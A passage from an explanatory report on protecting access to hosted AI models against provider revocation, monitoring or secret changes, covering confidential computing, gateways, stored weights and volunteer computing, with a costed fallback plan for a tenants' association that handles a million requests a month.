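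### Why cryptography can't keep a service running

No proof can force a company to use chips and electricity to produce a reply it doesn't want to give. Sealed hardware can also add a new way to stop the service, since Apple's devices trust only software that Apple has approved.

Anonymous access makes it harder for a provider to cut off a particular critic or rival, because the provider can't tell its customers apart. For the same reason, the provider can't obey an order to exclude only some of them. If it received a letter like Lutnick's, it would have to shut everyone out, as Anthropic did.

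Confidential computing could allow a compromise, because it hides the weights from the machine's owner and the requests from outsiders. A developer could install a closed model in a hospital's own server room without revealing the weights. The hospital could keep using the model if its internet connection failed, but the machine would need a decryption key to restart, and whoever held that key could refuse to supply it. An independent trustee might hold the key instead of the developer.

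The usual protection is access to another provider. A *gateway* is software that uses accounts with several providers. It sends each request to a preferred provider and tries the next one if the request fails or times out. AI Ping, the Chinese service described earlier, could choose among 23 hosts for DeepSeek's models. But a company that runs a gateway can also read requests and close accounts, so a customer should also have a direct account with at least one host. And if one government has authority over all the hosts, there may be none that will accept the request.

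Storing the weights avoids this problem, provided the customer also stores what is needed to run them. Lee and colleagues found that llama.cpp, the free program for running models at home, can load models directly from Hugging Face and includes scripts that convert the site's files. An organization that relies on these features should keep the converted file and a working version of the program in case it can't reach the site.

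Volunteers could also share the work by each holding part of a model. Kimi K2 needs about 500 GB at 4 bits per weight, which would take 21 home graphics cards with 24 GB each. Every token would have to pass through all 21 machines. If each step took 50 milliseconds, a reply of 500 tokens would take nearly nine minutes. The group could work on several replies at once, but a volunteer who switched off a computer would interrupt all of them unless someone else had the same part. No single provider could revoke the user's access, but the user would have to trust many strangers with the data, because volunteers might be able to reconstruct some of the text from the numbers passing through their machines.

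### A fallback plan for one million requests a month

Suppose a national tenants' association uses a single closed model to handle all of the million requests it receives each month. The association divides the work by difficulty.

| Task | Requests a month | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions and ranking passages of housing law | 600,000 | Small model on the association's own machine |
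| Summarising contracts and writing standard letters | 300,000 | Model with 30 billion weights on a rented H100 |
| Analysing disputed clauses | 100,000 | Large open-weight model at a second host |

Ranking is a good task to move to open models first. Lin and colleagues trained ranking models that score each document separately, so an organization can add one to an existing search system without rebuilding the rest. They expect early systems to use a closed model to coordinate the work and open models to do the searches.

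The association tests each task in advance on 400 old requests, with personal details removed. Its lawyers compare the two models' replies without knowing which is which, and count serious errors. If the fallback makes serious errors in 4% of these replies, its true rate is probably between about 2% and 6%. That is precise enough to reject a bad model, but not to tell a 4% error rate from a 5% one. The association repeats the test whenever either model changes.

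The summaries average 0.12 requests a second. If the busiest hour has five times the usual traffic, the machine must handle 0.58 a second. In tests by Wang and colleagues, one H100 running a model of this size handled about 1.01 requests a second normally and 0.84 in sealed mode. One chip should therefore be enough, though the association would have to check this with contracts of realistic length.

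The remaining figures are assumptions. Renting the chip at $3 an hour costs $2,160 a month. A $3,400 graphics card for the sorting model costs about $94 a month over three years, and a monthly day of an engineer's time costs $600:

$2,160 + $94 + $600 = $2,854 a month

The association's normal bill is $3,720 if each request uses 2,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $1.86, the average for closed models in mid-2025. An idle fallback would add about three quarters to that. But if the rented chip handles the summaries every day, the hosted bill falls by $1,116 and the net cost of the fallback drops to $1,738. Daily use also lets the association find faults before an emergency.

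Once a month, the engineer blocks the main provider for an hour to test the switch. Sorting should move to the local machine within seconds, and summaries already run on the rented chip. Moving disputed clauses to the second host takes a few minutes if the account, instructions and spending limit are ready. Without this preparation, the whole move could take weeks, mostly because lawyers would have to check the new model's work.

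The plan is weakest if the second host also closes the account. Renting the 64 chips recommended for Kimi K3 would cost $192 an hour at the same rate, or about $138,000 a month. The association can't afford that, so its human advisers would take the eviction cases, and everyone else with a disputed clause would have to wait.

### Tools and the levers they limit

None of the cryptographic tools stops a provider from setting the price or the rules.

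| Tool | Lever it limits | Evidence on cost | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Monitoring; secret changes to software | 1.5% to 17% less throughput in the tests above; 30% to 40% with poorly configured software | Chip makers, whoever approves the software, and whoever guards the machines |
| Anonymous tokens and relays | Monitoring of who asks; selective revocation | In use at Google and Apple; anonymous payment is still a proposal | Relay operators, and that the text doesn't identify its author |
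| Encrypted computation | Monitoring | Infeasible for large models in late 2025 | The encryption, or that the companies don't combine their shares |
| Signed version records | Secret changes | Small once sealed hardware is in place | Chip makers, and that the record covers weights and instructions |
| Proofs of inference | Secret changes | Substantial for large models | An auditor, to confirm that the model is the advertised one |
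| Gateway | Revocation | Little beyond the price of a second account | The gateway company, and that one government can't stop every host |
| Stored weights and tested machines | All four, for the stored copy | $1,738 to $2,854 a month in the example, for nine tenths of requests | The cloud company, if the machines are rented |
| Volunteer computing | Revocation | Minutes per reply in the example | Volunteers, with both the data and the service |
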